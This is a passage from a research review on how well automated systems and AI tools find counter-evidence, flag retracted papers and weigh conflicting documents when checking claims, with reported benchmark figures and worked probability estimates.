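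To test whether leaks affected a trained system, they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to predict a claim's verdict from the search results. They then tested it on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and unleaked results, showing it one kind at a time. It chose the correct verdict out of six 57.6% of the time with leaked results and 25.8% of the time with unleaked results, which was slightly worse than the 28.8% for a model that saw only the claim.

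The model had trained on both leaked and unleaked results, so it had learned to look for leaks. A model trained only on unleaked results might have used them better. The Snopes claims are less informative because so many were false that always answering "false" would have scored 73%, more than the model scored with either kind of evidence.

### Attempts to keep the answer out

The simplest protection against leaks is to exclude the fact-check that the claim came from. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) notes that leaks persist even then, because other organisations check the same claim or repeat the verdict.

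*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) also limited evidence by date. Its annotators couldn't cite the original fact-check, and their search tool showed only pages published before the claim. The date limit is approximate because Google sometimes misdates pages, and annotators who couldn't date a claim used the date of the fact-check, which may have appeared several days later. About 6% of answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the claim earlier.

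Stricter filters can leave little evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a search that excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "debunk". The search found no evidence at all for 667 claims. Some of those claims may have had nothing else written about them, but a word filter will also remove legitimate reporting.

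Another approach is to search only the documents that fact-checkers link to. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (2024) used links from the British organisation Full Fact to simulate a claim that has not yet been fact-checked. It excluded social media links and the claim's own source, because the source could be misleading. This is sensible when a system treats every document as reliable, but it also removes the document needed to show that someone misread the source.

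Schlichtkrull and colleagues took a different view of the source problem. They record who made each claim and argue that a system can recover the person's reasons by asking further questions, though they don't guarantee that it will. A small check of 20 claims gives this some support. Google searches using the claim and model-written questions found useful evidence for only 9 claims, while searches using the annotators' questions would have found correct evidence for 16. But the annotators knew what to ask because they had read the fact-checks.

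Published fact-checks that leak into the retrieved evidence spoil a test, but a rater checking an old rumour should still see them. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) explores ways to extract evidence from such articles so that other systems can reuse it. It is still hard to predict how the system will do on claims that nobody has checked.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights PolitiFact's six verdicts equally. But GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46% of its answers, so much of the gain may have come from looking up the verdict. Google's Gemini models gave almost no links, and search didn't improve their scores.

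The researchers also gave models summaries of PolitiFact articles, which raised GPT-4o's score to as high as 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results 96% of the time, so the models could score well by copying the verdict. Retrieving summaries is a good way to match new posts to old fact-checks, but the scores show little about finding counter-evidence to a new claim.

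### Tracing a claim to the study it misreads

If most refutations depend on a claim's source, a system could start with that source. *Missci* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for this, built from articles by Health Feedback, an organisation that checks health claims with scientists. Of 527 articles about inaccurate claims, 150 linked to a scientific publication that the claim misrepresented. Annotators turned these into 184 arguments, each with a claim, an accurate finding from the study and one or more errors needed to get from the finding to the claim.

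The claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 is based on a study that found chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection. But the study used cells in a laboratory and the virus that causes SARS. To accept the claim, a reader has to assume that the result carries over from cells to people and from one virus to the other. By stating these assumptions, a system can give a rater a reason to doubt the claim without finding another study.

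When given the accurate finding and the relevant limitation, GPT-4 was fairly good at writing the assumption that fills the gap between study and claim. With the better of two prompts, people judged that 87% of its assumptions filled the gap. But this leaves out the hardest part of handling a new claim, which is finding the limitations in the study. Here, annotators had taken them from the fact-checks.

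The follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024), supplied the studies' own text for 114 of the arguments. When given a passage the claim relied on, an embedding model ranked an undermining passage first 65% of the time, compared with 62% for BM25 and 33% to 46% for stance classifiers. The fact that researchers used monkey cells can undermine a claim about a cure without contradicting it, so a classifier trained to spot contradictions is likely to miss it.

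Models did not always interpret the retrieved passages correctly. The table shows how often four language models accepted claims before and after receiving evidence. For the false claims, the evidence was the relevant passages from the misrepresented study.

| Model | False claims accepted: no evidence | False claims accepted: with evidence | True claims accepted: no evidence | True claims accepted: with evidence |
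|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 44% | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 24% | 30% | 59% |

The low figures in the first column are partly due to another kind of leak, since the models had probably read about these claims in training. Even so, every model accepted more false claims after reading a study that didn't support them. Newer models would probably do better, but the error is worrying for cited answers because a model that misreads a study this way would also approve it as a citation.

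Asking models to look for errors caused the opposite problem. In preliminary tests, they reported a fallacy in 85% to 99% of false claims, but also in 78% to 99% of true ones. Even with the most favourable combination, 99% and 78%, a reported fallacy would raise the chance that a claim is false only from 50% to 56%. The prompts asked which fallacy applied without asking whether there was one, so a better prompt might reduce these false alarms.

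### What finding nothing tells a rater

The 2022 count makes it possible to estimate how much an empty "against" column should reassure someone. Suppose that:

- a claim has a 50% chance of being false
- direct counter-evidence exists for 27% of false claims
- the search finds and correctly labels it 80% of the time
- the system wrongly shows a passage for 5% of true claims, and makes no such mistake on false ones.

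The system then shows counter-evidence for 0.27 × 0.80, or about 22%, of false claims, and nothing for the other 78%. It shows nothing for 95% of true claims. The chance that a claim is false when the column is empty is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.784}{0.5 \times 0.784 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.45$$

Finding nothing lowers the chance only from 50% to 45%. A better search would barely help, because even one that found every piece of direct counter-evidence would lower it to 43%. With a sample of only 75, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%, but across that range the chance after finding nothing varies only from 47% to 42%.

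A passage in the column is far more informative, raising the chance that the claim is false to 81%. That figure depends heavily on the 5% false-alarm rate, which is optimistic. If 40% of claims, true or false, got a false alarm, a passage would raise the chance to only 57%.

### Would errors in AI answers be easier to contradict?

PolitiFact and Snopes choose claims that are prominent and potentially harmful, and such claims often spread because reliable information is scarce. Glockner and colleagues warn that their findings don't extend even to other kinds of misinformation. An AI system that gives the wrong year for a treaty makes a different kind of mistake, one that any encyclopedia would contradict. Similarly, Huang and Deng's system corrected a wrong prize winner by finding a list of recipients.

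The next table repeats the calculation with larger shares of false claims that have direct counter-evidence. The other assumptions stay the same.

| False claims with direct counter-evidence | Chance the claim is false if the search finds nothing | Chance it is false if the search finds something |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 45% | 81% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% |
| 80% | 27% | 93% |
| 100% | 17% | 94% |

For simple facts about well-documented subjects, the lower rows seem more realistic, and an empty column would be real evidence that the answer is right. But some numerical claims have no ordinary source to contradict them. The 2022 study included the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, and fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a decade-old document from the US aid agency. An AI system could repeat that figure from the same document.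 It could also invent a quotation, and nobody will have published a page saying that the person never said it.

Unlike rumours, cited answers name a source, so a system can check the cited study for limitations, such as a small sample or the use of laboratory cells, without first having to trace the claim. The citation may not be where the claim came from, because a model can write a sentence from memory and attach a source afterwards. A rater can still reject the citation if the source doesn't support the sentence, but the sentence could still be true.

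Developers could replace the 27% with their own figure by collecting wrong claims from their system's answers and having people search for published passages that contradict each one. They would need to count wrong dates separately from misread studies. With a single average, an empty column of contradicting evidence would seem too reassuring for claims about studies and not reassuring enough for dates.

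## Tools in use for scientific papers: contrasting citations and retraction notices

When an AI system cites a research paper, checking what later papers said about it takes less work than searching the whole literature for counter-evidence. A team that fails to reproduce the power-posing result will almost certainly cite the 2010 paper, so following citations to that paper leads to the replication whatever wording it uses. If a journal has withdrawn the cited paper, a database lookup can show this without any search.

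### From a citing sentence to a label

A citation-context classifier needs the full text of the citing paper, because a reference list shows only that one paper cited another. Software finds each citation marker, such as "[4]", and matches it to a paper in the reference list. It then extracts the sentence containing the marker, often with the neighbouring sentences, and a model trained on human-labelled examples classifies what the sentence says about the cited paper.

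scite, a commercial citation index, works this way. It displays the citing sentence with the sentences before and after it, and labels the citation "supporting", "contrasting" or "mentioning". Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Bakker et al*, explain the company's rules. A supporting or contrasting citation must offer evidence or a theoretical argument, and tone alone doesn't count. The table summarises four of their examples.

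| What the later paper says | scite's label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cell lines showed abnormalities similar to those in earlier work | Supporting | New data agree |
| Unlike several earlier studies, it found no group differences in brain activity | Contrasting | New data disagree |
| One group's findings are "consistent with" another's | Mentioning | No new evidence |
| A "now-discredited" paper linking vaccines to autism put parents off vaccination | Mentioning | Criticism without new evidence |

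Each label applies to a single statement, so the 2015 power-posing replication could produce both a contrasting citation (on testosterone) and a supporting one (on feelings of power). A rater needs to read the statements themselves, because the totals alone, one for and one against, would not show that both came from the same experiment.

### An outside test, and the company's reply

Scite reports that, on average, 92.6% of citation statements are mentioning, 6.5% are supporting and 0.8% are contrasting. Rife and colleagues refer readers to a 2021 paper by the company's own team for information on scite's accuracy.

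In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) independently tested scite by looking up 324 citations to retracted papers made by systematic reviews in pharmacy. Scite had labels for only 98. For most of the others, it either had no record of the review's citation or lacked the full text.

scite labelled 96 of the 98 as mentioning, two as supporting and none as contrasting. The librarians judged that 39 were mentioning, 42 supporting and 17 contrasting, so scite had missed all 17. They saw scite's label before recording their own judgment, which would probably have made them more likely to agree with it. Because scite never used the contrasting label, the test can't show how often that label is right when it does appear, and classifiers tend to be least reliable on rare labels.

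Rife and colleagues, who all work for scite's parent company and own shares in it, reply that Bakker and colleagues defined contrasting citations differently from scite. The librarians counted a citation as contrasting if the review said the paper had been retracted or discussed concerns about the research. Under scite's rules, a citation that only notes a retraction is a mention, because it presents no contrary findings.

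This is a fair objection to calling all 17 cases errors. But some of the reviews may have made real arguments against the research, which scite's rules do count as contrasting. Rife and colleagues did not relabel the 98 citations by their own rules, and say that the librarians' earlier paper gave no access to the specific examples. They illustrated the disagreement with other citations, and at least one is a poor choice. They say the librarians would call a background sentence defining metabolic syndrome supporting, but the librarians reserved that label for papers included in a review's results, so they would probably have called it a mention too.

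For a rater, the definitions matter more than who was right about accuracy. A sentence saying that a journal has retracted a study gives a strong reason to doubt a claim based on that study, but someone who filters scite for contrasting citations won't see that sentence even if the software works as intended.

### Why few contrasting citations are weak reassurance

Authors mostly cite papers for background, methods or support, so contrasting citations are rare even for weak findings. If each citation had an independent 0.8% chance of being contrasting, a paper with 100 citations would have none about 45% of the time.

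Failed replications also often go unpublished, so the index can miss them. Suppose ten teams repeat an experiment and eight find no effect. If both successful teams publish but only one of the other eight does, the index will show two supporting citations and one contrasting citation.

Gaps in the index cause more contrasting citations to be missed. Suppose four published papers dispute a finding, as with power posing. If scite can label 30% of citations, as in the pharmacy sample, and its classifier recognises half of the contrasting ones (an invented figure), each of the four has a 15% chance of appearing as contrasting. The chance that none does is 0.85⁴, or 52%. The pharmacy figure may be out of date, since scite keeps adding papers, but a rater cannot tell how much is missing for a given paper.

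### Retraction records and their delays

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. Retraction Watch, an organisation that reports on retractions, maintains a database of them by hand. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article* (DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre) reports that citation-management software increasingly uses such databases to show retraction notices.

The simplest way to match a paper to such a record is by its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. Matching by title is less reliable, partly because some publishers add "RETRACTED" to the titles of retracted papers. Either method can miss a copy on a preprint server or personal website, which may have a different identifier or none.

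Retraction records have gaps. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky avoids calling its database comprehensive because an accurate one takes more manual work than anyone can pay for. Caitlin Bakker, who led the test of scite, told the magazine that publishers mark retractions in very different ways. Labels such as "correction" and "expression of concern" can cover anything from flawed data to a conflict of interest.

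Journals can take years to act on concerns about a paper. The Scientist's *integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes 172 papers that researchers reported to journals in 2019, alleging unethical conduct and irregular data. When editors issued notices, they did so an average of five years after publication. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that citations of these papers peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, whether or not they had received a notice. The typical notice therefore arrived around the peak, when the papers had already drawn many of their citations and the citation rate was about to fall anyway.

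A retraction doesn't prove that a finding is false, either. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet over flaws in how it had assigned participants, but also published a reanalysis with a similar conclusion. Failed replications alone rarely lead to a retraction, so the absence of a retraction notice is weak evidence for a claim like the one about testosterone.

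### Whether alerts change what researchers cite

DeVito and colleagues ran a randomised trial of RetractoBot, a system that emails authors to tell them they have cited a retracted paper. They randomly assigned 15,921 retracted articles, all published since 2000 and listed in PubMed, to two groups. RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited articles in one group and sent nothing for the other group. It sent 246,749 deliverable emails in January and February 2024.

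The researchers then counted new citations of the articles from May 2024 to May 2025, leaving a three-month gap for papers already in press. The alerts made no significant difference. The mean citation rate was 0.007 lower in the group with alerts (95% confidence interval from 0.055 lower to 0.041 higher).

Lack of awareness does seem to be part of the problem. Of 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions it listed. (That is a small share of the people contacted, and authors who were surprised may have been keener to reply.)

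Emailing people who had already cited an article might not reduce citations for several reasons. Many new citations presumably come from people who had never cited the article and so received no warning. Some authors will also have cited articles in both groups, and an email about one could have prompted them to check the others. DeVito and colleagues suggest that alerts in citation software may already be having an effect, which would apply to both groups. The trial is good evidence against emailing past citers as a way to stop citations, but much weaker evidence about a warning shown beside a citation while a rater is judging it.

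### Whether AI systems warn about retracted papers

A language model without web access must rely on what it learned in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention and been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

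When the models answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that the text provided didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that their answers were based on the abstract and not on anything learned in training. When they correctly identified a retracted paper, their explanations were usually partly or entirely wrong. Only 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers about unretracted papers falsely reported a retraction, but some of those included detailed, invented retraction notices.

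Asking a model to find a paper's flaws is no substitute for a retraction check. When Thelwall asked the same models whether published articles contained "clear errors" of method, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of articles in every journal he tried. Warnings this common would not help a rater decide which papers to distrust.

Most users won't ask about retractions. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier study in which Thelwall's team had ChatGPT assess the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or serious concerns, and most of the papers got high scores.

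Tools that search the literature could do better because they can look up a paper's current status. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none noted a retraction.

Consensus replied that it had lacked good retraction data and had since added several sources, including Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers, which gives its claim some independent support. Elicit said that it removes papers that OpenAlex, a research catalogue, flags as retracted. Ai2 said that its tool did not detect retractions automatically, and Perplexity said that it didn't claim to be fully accurate.

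In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran a broader test on free versions of AI tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most-cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it included in its overview or list without a warning.

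| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three are the tools built for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with retractions, though their test couldn't establish the cause. The scoring was strict in counting "heavily criticized" as a failure, but lenient in crediting a tool for leaving out a paper even if it hadn't found it. Copilot's low figure in the last column could reflect a weaker search. The test used only 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little.

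Repeating a question could also change the result. Consensus's answers earned different marks the second time on 19 of its 75 questions, and ChatGPT 4's on two. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* covers another study, which asked 21 chatbots to pick out the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt.

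Tools may be more likely to flag a retraction if it is well known. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, librarian Aaron Tay reports testing eight research assistants on a widely publicised 2020 paper about mentoring that was later retracted. Several flagged the retraction, including Ai2 ScholarQA, which had given no warnings in the magazine's test. A web search about a famous retraction is likely to return articles discussing it, so a tool can pass such a test without checking a database.

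These results are mostly from 2025, and newer versions may do better, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives a single anecdote in which the researchers asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted nine years earlier, in 2017, called it peer-reviewed and gave no warning.

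### Removing a retracted paper or flagging it

Elicit says it removes retracted papers from its search index, which protects people looking for sources. But a rater may be checking an answer that already cites a retracted paper, and if the search has no record of that paper, the "against" column could stay empty when it should show the retraction notice. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking citations after the model has written its answer, since nobody can remove what it learned from a paper in training. For raters, the check should return both the notice and its stated reason, because a retraction for fabricated data affects the claim very differently from one for duplicate publication.

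A retraction check covers only the paper the AI system cites. In the pharmacy sample, Bakker and colleagues judged that 42 of the 98 citations used a retracted paper as evidence without a warning or serious criticism. If an AI system cited one of those reviews, its citation would pass the check even though part of the evidence behind its answer had been retracted.

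## Experiments with language models that read conflicting documents

A successful search can return more evidence than a rater has time to read. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 16,000 characters of evidence per claim, or roughly 2,500 words. At that length, an answer with eight claims would come with about 20,000 words of evidence. A developer may therefore have a language model read the passages first and give the rater a verdict or a summary.

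This adds another place for errors. The model may favor the weaker source, repeat what it learned in training, or label compatible passages as contradictory. CounterRefine made this last error when it replaced a correct answer about who appointed an Indian chief justice. A rater who sees only the model's conclusion is unlikely to notice such errors.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some documents directly contradict each other. Mehr News Agency carried a report that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. The BBC reported that Pogba called such stories "total fake" and planned to sue. To resolve this conflict, a model has to assess which outlet is more reliable.

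A document can also contradict what a model learned in training. For example, a model that learned that power posing raises testosterone may discount a failed replication it is given.

Other conflicts are only apparent. Two pages that name different prime ministers may come from different years, and two that give different birthplaces for John Smith may describe different men. The best response is to add the dates or explain that there are two men, rather than choose between the pages. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models that answer from retrieved documents struggled most with facts that change over time. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced CONFLICTS, a dataset built with the help of human annotators for studying how models with search handle conflicting sources.

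### What sways a model

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) built an early test, ConflictingQA, from controversial questions and web pages that answer them differently. They searched for pages using both a "yes" and a "no" version of each question, and the two searches returned many of the same pages. They kept only paragraphs whose stance the tested model could identify, so that misreadings would not distort the measure of which paragraphs influenced its answers. The version for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

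A page's relevance to the question influenced the models more than features people use to judge credibility, such as references to other sources. However, Llama 2 is long out of date.

Hagström and colleagues tested smaller models on passages from real searches. Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 pairs of a claim and a passage, covering 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources. For each claim, one passage was the fact-checkers' summary, and the rest were retrieved automatically from Google and Bing. Half of the retrieved passages took no clear stance or weren't enough to settle the claim.

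To find conflicts with memory, the researchers asked each model about a claim without any passage, then compared its answer with the passage's stance. Llama 3.1 8B's answers conflicted with 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID and 97% of those in CounterFact, a dataset of artificially altered facts. A rate of 58% is not rare, although the researchers describe such conflicts as rare in retrieved text. The choice of claims may explain part of this rate, since fact-checkers mostly examine false claims and a model that guesses "false" will disagree with most supporting passages.

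They also measured how far a passage moved the model. If $p$ is the probability of an answer without the passage and $p'$ is its probability with it, the change is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} (p'-p)/(1-p) & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\ (p'-p)/p & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

The final score averages the changes for "true", "false" and "none", after reversing the sign for answers that the passage should make less likely. Suppose a refuting passage lowers "true" from 0.6 to 0.2, raises "false" from 0.3 to 0.7 and leaves "none" at 0.1. The changes are −0.67, 0.57 and 0, so the score is (0.67 + 0.57 + 0)/3 = 0.41. A negative score means the passage pushed the model away from the answer the passage supports.

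Refuting passages often produced negative scores on artificial datasets but rarely did on DRUID, which is encouraging for anyone who wants models to use counter-evidence. A passage's similarity to the claim and its references to other sources had little bearing on its influence. Llama followed refuting passages more closely when they came from fact-checking sites and less closely when they were long. These correlations were small, and the test gave models one passage at a time, so it can't show which of two opposing passages would have more influence.

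### Telling a model who published each page

In the Pogba case, knowing that one outlet has a poor record would help. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues tested whether models use such information. They turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes/no questions and fetched Google's first ten results for each. GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages for 611 claims. Human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of those, 51 of them true and 236 false.

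The models received the five most relevant paragraphs for each question, with or without a description of each publisher from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The table gives results for the 287 confirmed conflicts. The score, macro-F1, averages performance on true and false claims, so a model can't do well by always answering "no".

| How the model used the paragraphs | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
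|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Reason before answering | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Answer from each paragraph, then take a majority vote | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Answer directly, with publisher descriptions | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Reason first, with publisher descriptions | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Rank paragraphs partly by credibility, then answer | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |

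Publisher descriptions improved results by only 0.3 to 4.5 points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 on the full set of 611 claims, but their table shows a gain of only about 3 points over a direct answer. The models' direct answers were right for 70% to 78% of the 287 claims, which is worse than the 82% they would have gotten right by always answering "no".

Using credibility to rank paragraphs made results worse for all three models. A trustworthy outlet may have nothing useful to say about a claim, and its paragraphs can displace better evidence. Ge and colleagues also warn that removing unreliable sources can remove counter-evidence. A developer would do better to keep passages from these sources and describe their publishers.

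Majority voting did worst. Its scores imply that it labelled only two of the 51 true claims as true. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" for every paragraph, so they may have answered "no" whenever a paragraph didn't settle the question. A display that counted passages for and against a claim could also wrongly count inconclusive passages as evidence against it.

### An advocate, a challenger and an auditor

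Another way to handle conflict is to have models argue opposite sides and present their arguments to another model rather than to human judges. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They removed the search step by giving every procedure the same evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim usually had eight passages, which mixed the annotators' questions and answers about that claim with items written for other claims.

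The simplest procedure used a single "judge", a model that read everything and returned one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. Another procedure ran the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict.

The most elaborate procedure, called a Tribunal, divided the work:

- An advocate proposed findings for or against the claim, with quotations.
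- A challenger looked for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, without seeing the advocate's reply.
- Software checked that each quotation was real.
- An auditor read the quotations without knowing who had proposed them or which side they were meant to support.

Software accepted a finding only if the auditor independently read it the same way as the role that proposed it. If the accepted findings all agreed, they determined the verdict. If the software accepted none, the Tribunal abstained, which counted as "not enough information".

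The table shows results for models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computation it uses.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Correct on "conflicting" claims, of 45 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 7 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 6 | 18,678 |
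| Tribunal, Qwen 9B | 164 | 0 | 17,244 |
| Judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 1 | 3,824 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B | 156 | 0 | 16,709 |
| Judge, Gemma 31B | 157 | 1 | 3,909 |

On its own, the 9B Tribunal did worse than the 9B judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had right. When it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, about the same as the judge's 75%. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the judge's otherwise gave 195 correct verdicts, although this also overturned seven that the judge had right. Running the judge five times did as well as this combination with a similar amount of compute, so the extra roles didn't improve accuracy more than repeated judging did.

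Larger models did worse for a similar reason. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight-month sentences. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge followed its instructions more literally and answered "not enough information". The team had developed the prompts on the 9B model, compressed all the models to save memory and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

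Changing the advocate and challenger models made little difference to the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when the other roles used different models. Tribunals with the same advocate and challenger but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. A developer who can choose only one model carefully should therefore probably choose the auditor, which checks how each passage relates to the claim.

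An auditor from another company might seem a good way to catch errors that models from one family share. The study measured shared errors with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two judges are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their errors were independent. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time would match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of claims by chance. If they matched on 90%, κ would be 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69.

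The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge agreed more (κ = 0.78) than the two Qwen judges did (κ = 0.52). Models from different companies can evidently make much the same mistakes, so a developer has to measure judges' independence rather than infer it from the brand.

### When the evidence is missing

The study also removed the annotated evidence and left only the items written for other claims. The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 9B Tribunal on 38. Most of these verdicts matched the annotators' label, so some of the leftover items may have been relevant, or the models may have answered from memory.

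At least one wrong verdict can't be explained this way. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One leftover item, about an unrelated news story, said that a statement came from a prank website called React 365. Both the advocate and the challenger quoted this as refuting the vegan claim, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the software check, and the Tribunal returned "refuted".

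The prompt told the challenger never to manufacture an opposing position. But in the main test, the 9B models proposed at least one finding in every case, while the 27B models proposed none in 26 to 30 of 300 cases. The auditors accepted about one in ten findings when the evidence was missing, compared with half in the main test. A system that searches for counter-evidence needs similar auditing, because its challenger will often have no useful evidence.

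### Errors before and after the evidence arrives

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues restored the search step. They used 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 (a version with deliberately difficult claims) and AVeriTeC. A 9B judge model checked each claim twice, once with a small store of evidence that annotators had selected and once with a full collection. The full collection was 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for the two FEVER sets and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

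The system ran a single search combining lexical and dense retrieval, then reranked the results. With the small stores, it was right on 81% of FEVER claims, 74% of FEVER 2.0 claims and 65% of AVeriTeC claims. With the full collections, these figures fell to 62%, 57% and 36%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC.

The next table traces the errors on claims that had annotated evidence.

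| What happened to the annotated evidence | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It wasn't in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The system dropped it before the judge read it | 2 | 3 |
| The run failed for technical reasons | 4 | 2 |
| The judge received it, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, nearly all the errors occurred after retrieval. With the full collections, most errors occurred when evidence was missing, and all 37 such errors in the first row were on AVeriTeC claims. The columns aren't fully comparable, because for AVeriTeC in the full collections "received" means only that the judge was given at least one passage from every page the annotators cited. Other pages could also have settled some of these claims.

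Many of the later errors were abstentions. In the small-store test, the system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though the judge had all the annotated evidence. The judge abstained on 15. For the other 18, it reached a verdict, but software rules meant to block unsupported verdicts overrode it. One rule required extra checks for claims that reported someone's words. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because it treated "states" as a verb. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct.

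In four of the 15 cases, the judge learned that a claim had started on a satirical or fake news site but didn't count this as refuting it. Professional fact-checkers often reject claims on exactly those grounds. (Claude proposed the categories for these cases, and nobody checked them independently.)

On Wikipedia, the larger collection caused a different problem. The system was right on 101 of the 128 claims with annotated evidence, with either the small stores or the full collection. But on 65 claims that the annotators said Wikipedia couldn't settle, its correct answers fell from 49 to 14, nearly always because it declared the claim supported or refuted. The small stores often had nothing relevant to these claims, whereas the full collection supplied related pages, which the judge apparently treated as stronger evidence than they were. The researchers didn't check whether some of those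 verdicts were justified, so annotation errors could explain part of the drop.

More searching didn't improve accuracy. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches used about nine model calls per claim and was right on 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search. The judge's verdicts also varied on identical input, changing on 20 of 293 claims in one repeat of the small-store test.

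### One verdict, a warning or both passages

These results give little reason to rely on a single verdict, even though one is quick to read. Even when given the annotated evidence, the 9B judge was wrong on 38% of the 300 AVeriTeC claims. A verdict can also completely hide whether the documents disagreed. For example, *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to consider conflicts between documents and choose the most reliable answer, but the model may reply only with "(A)" or "(B)".

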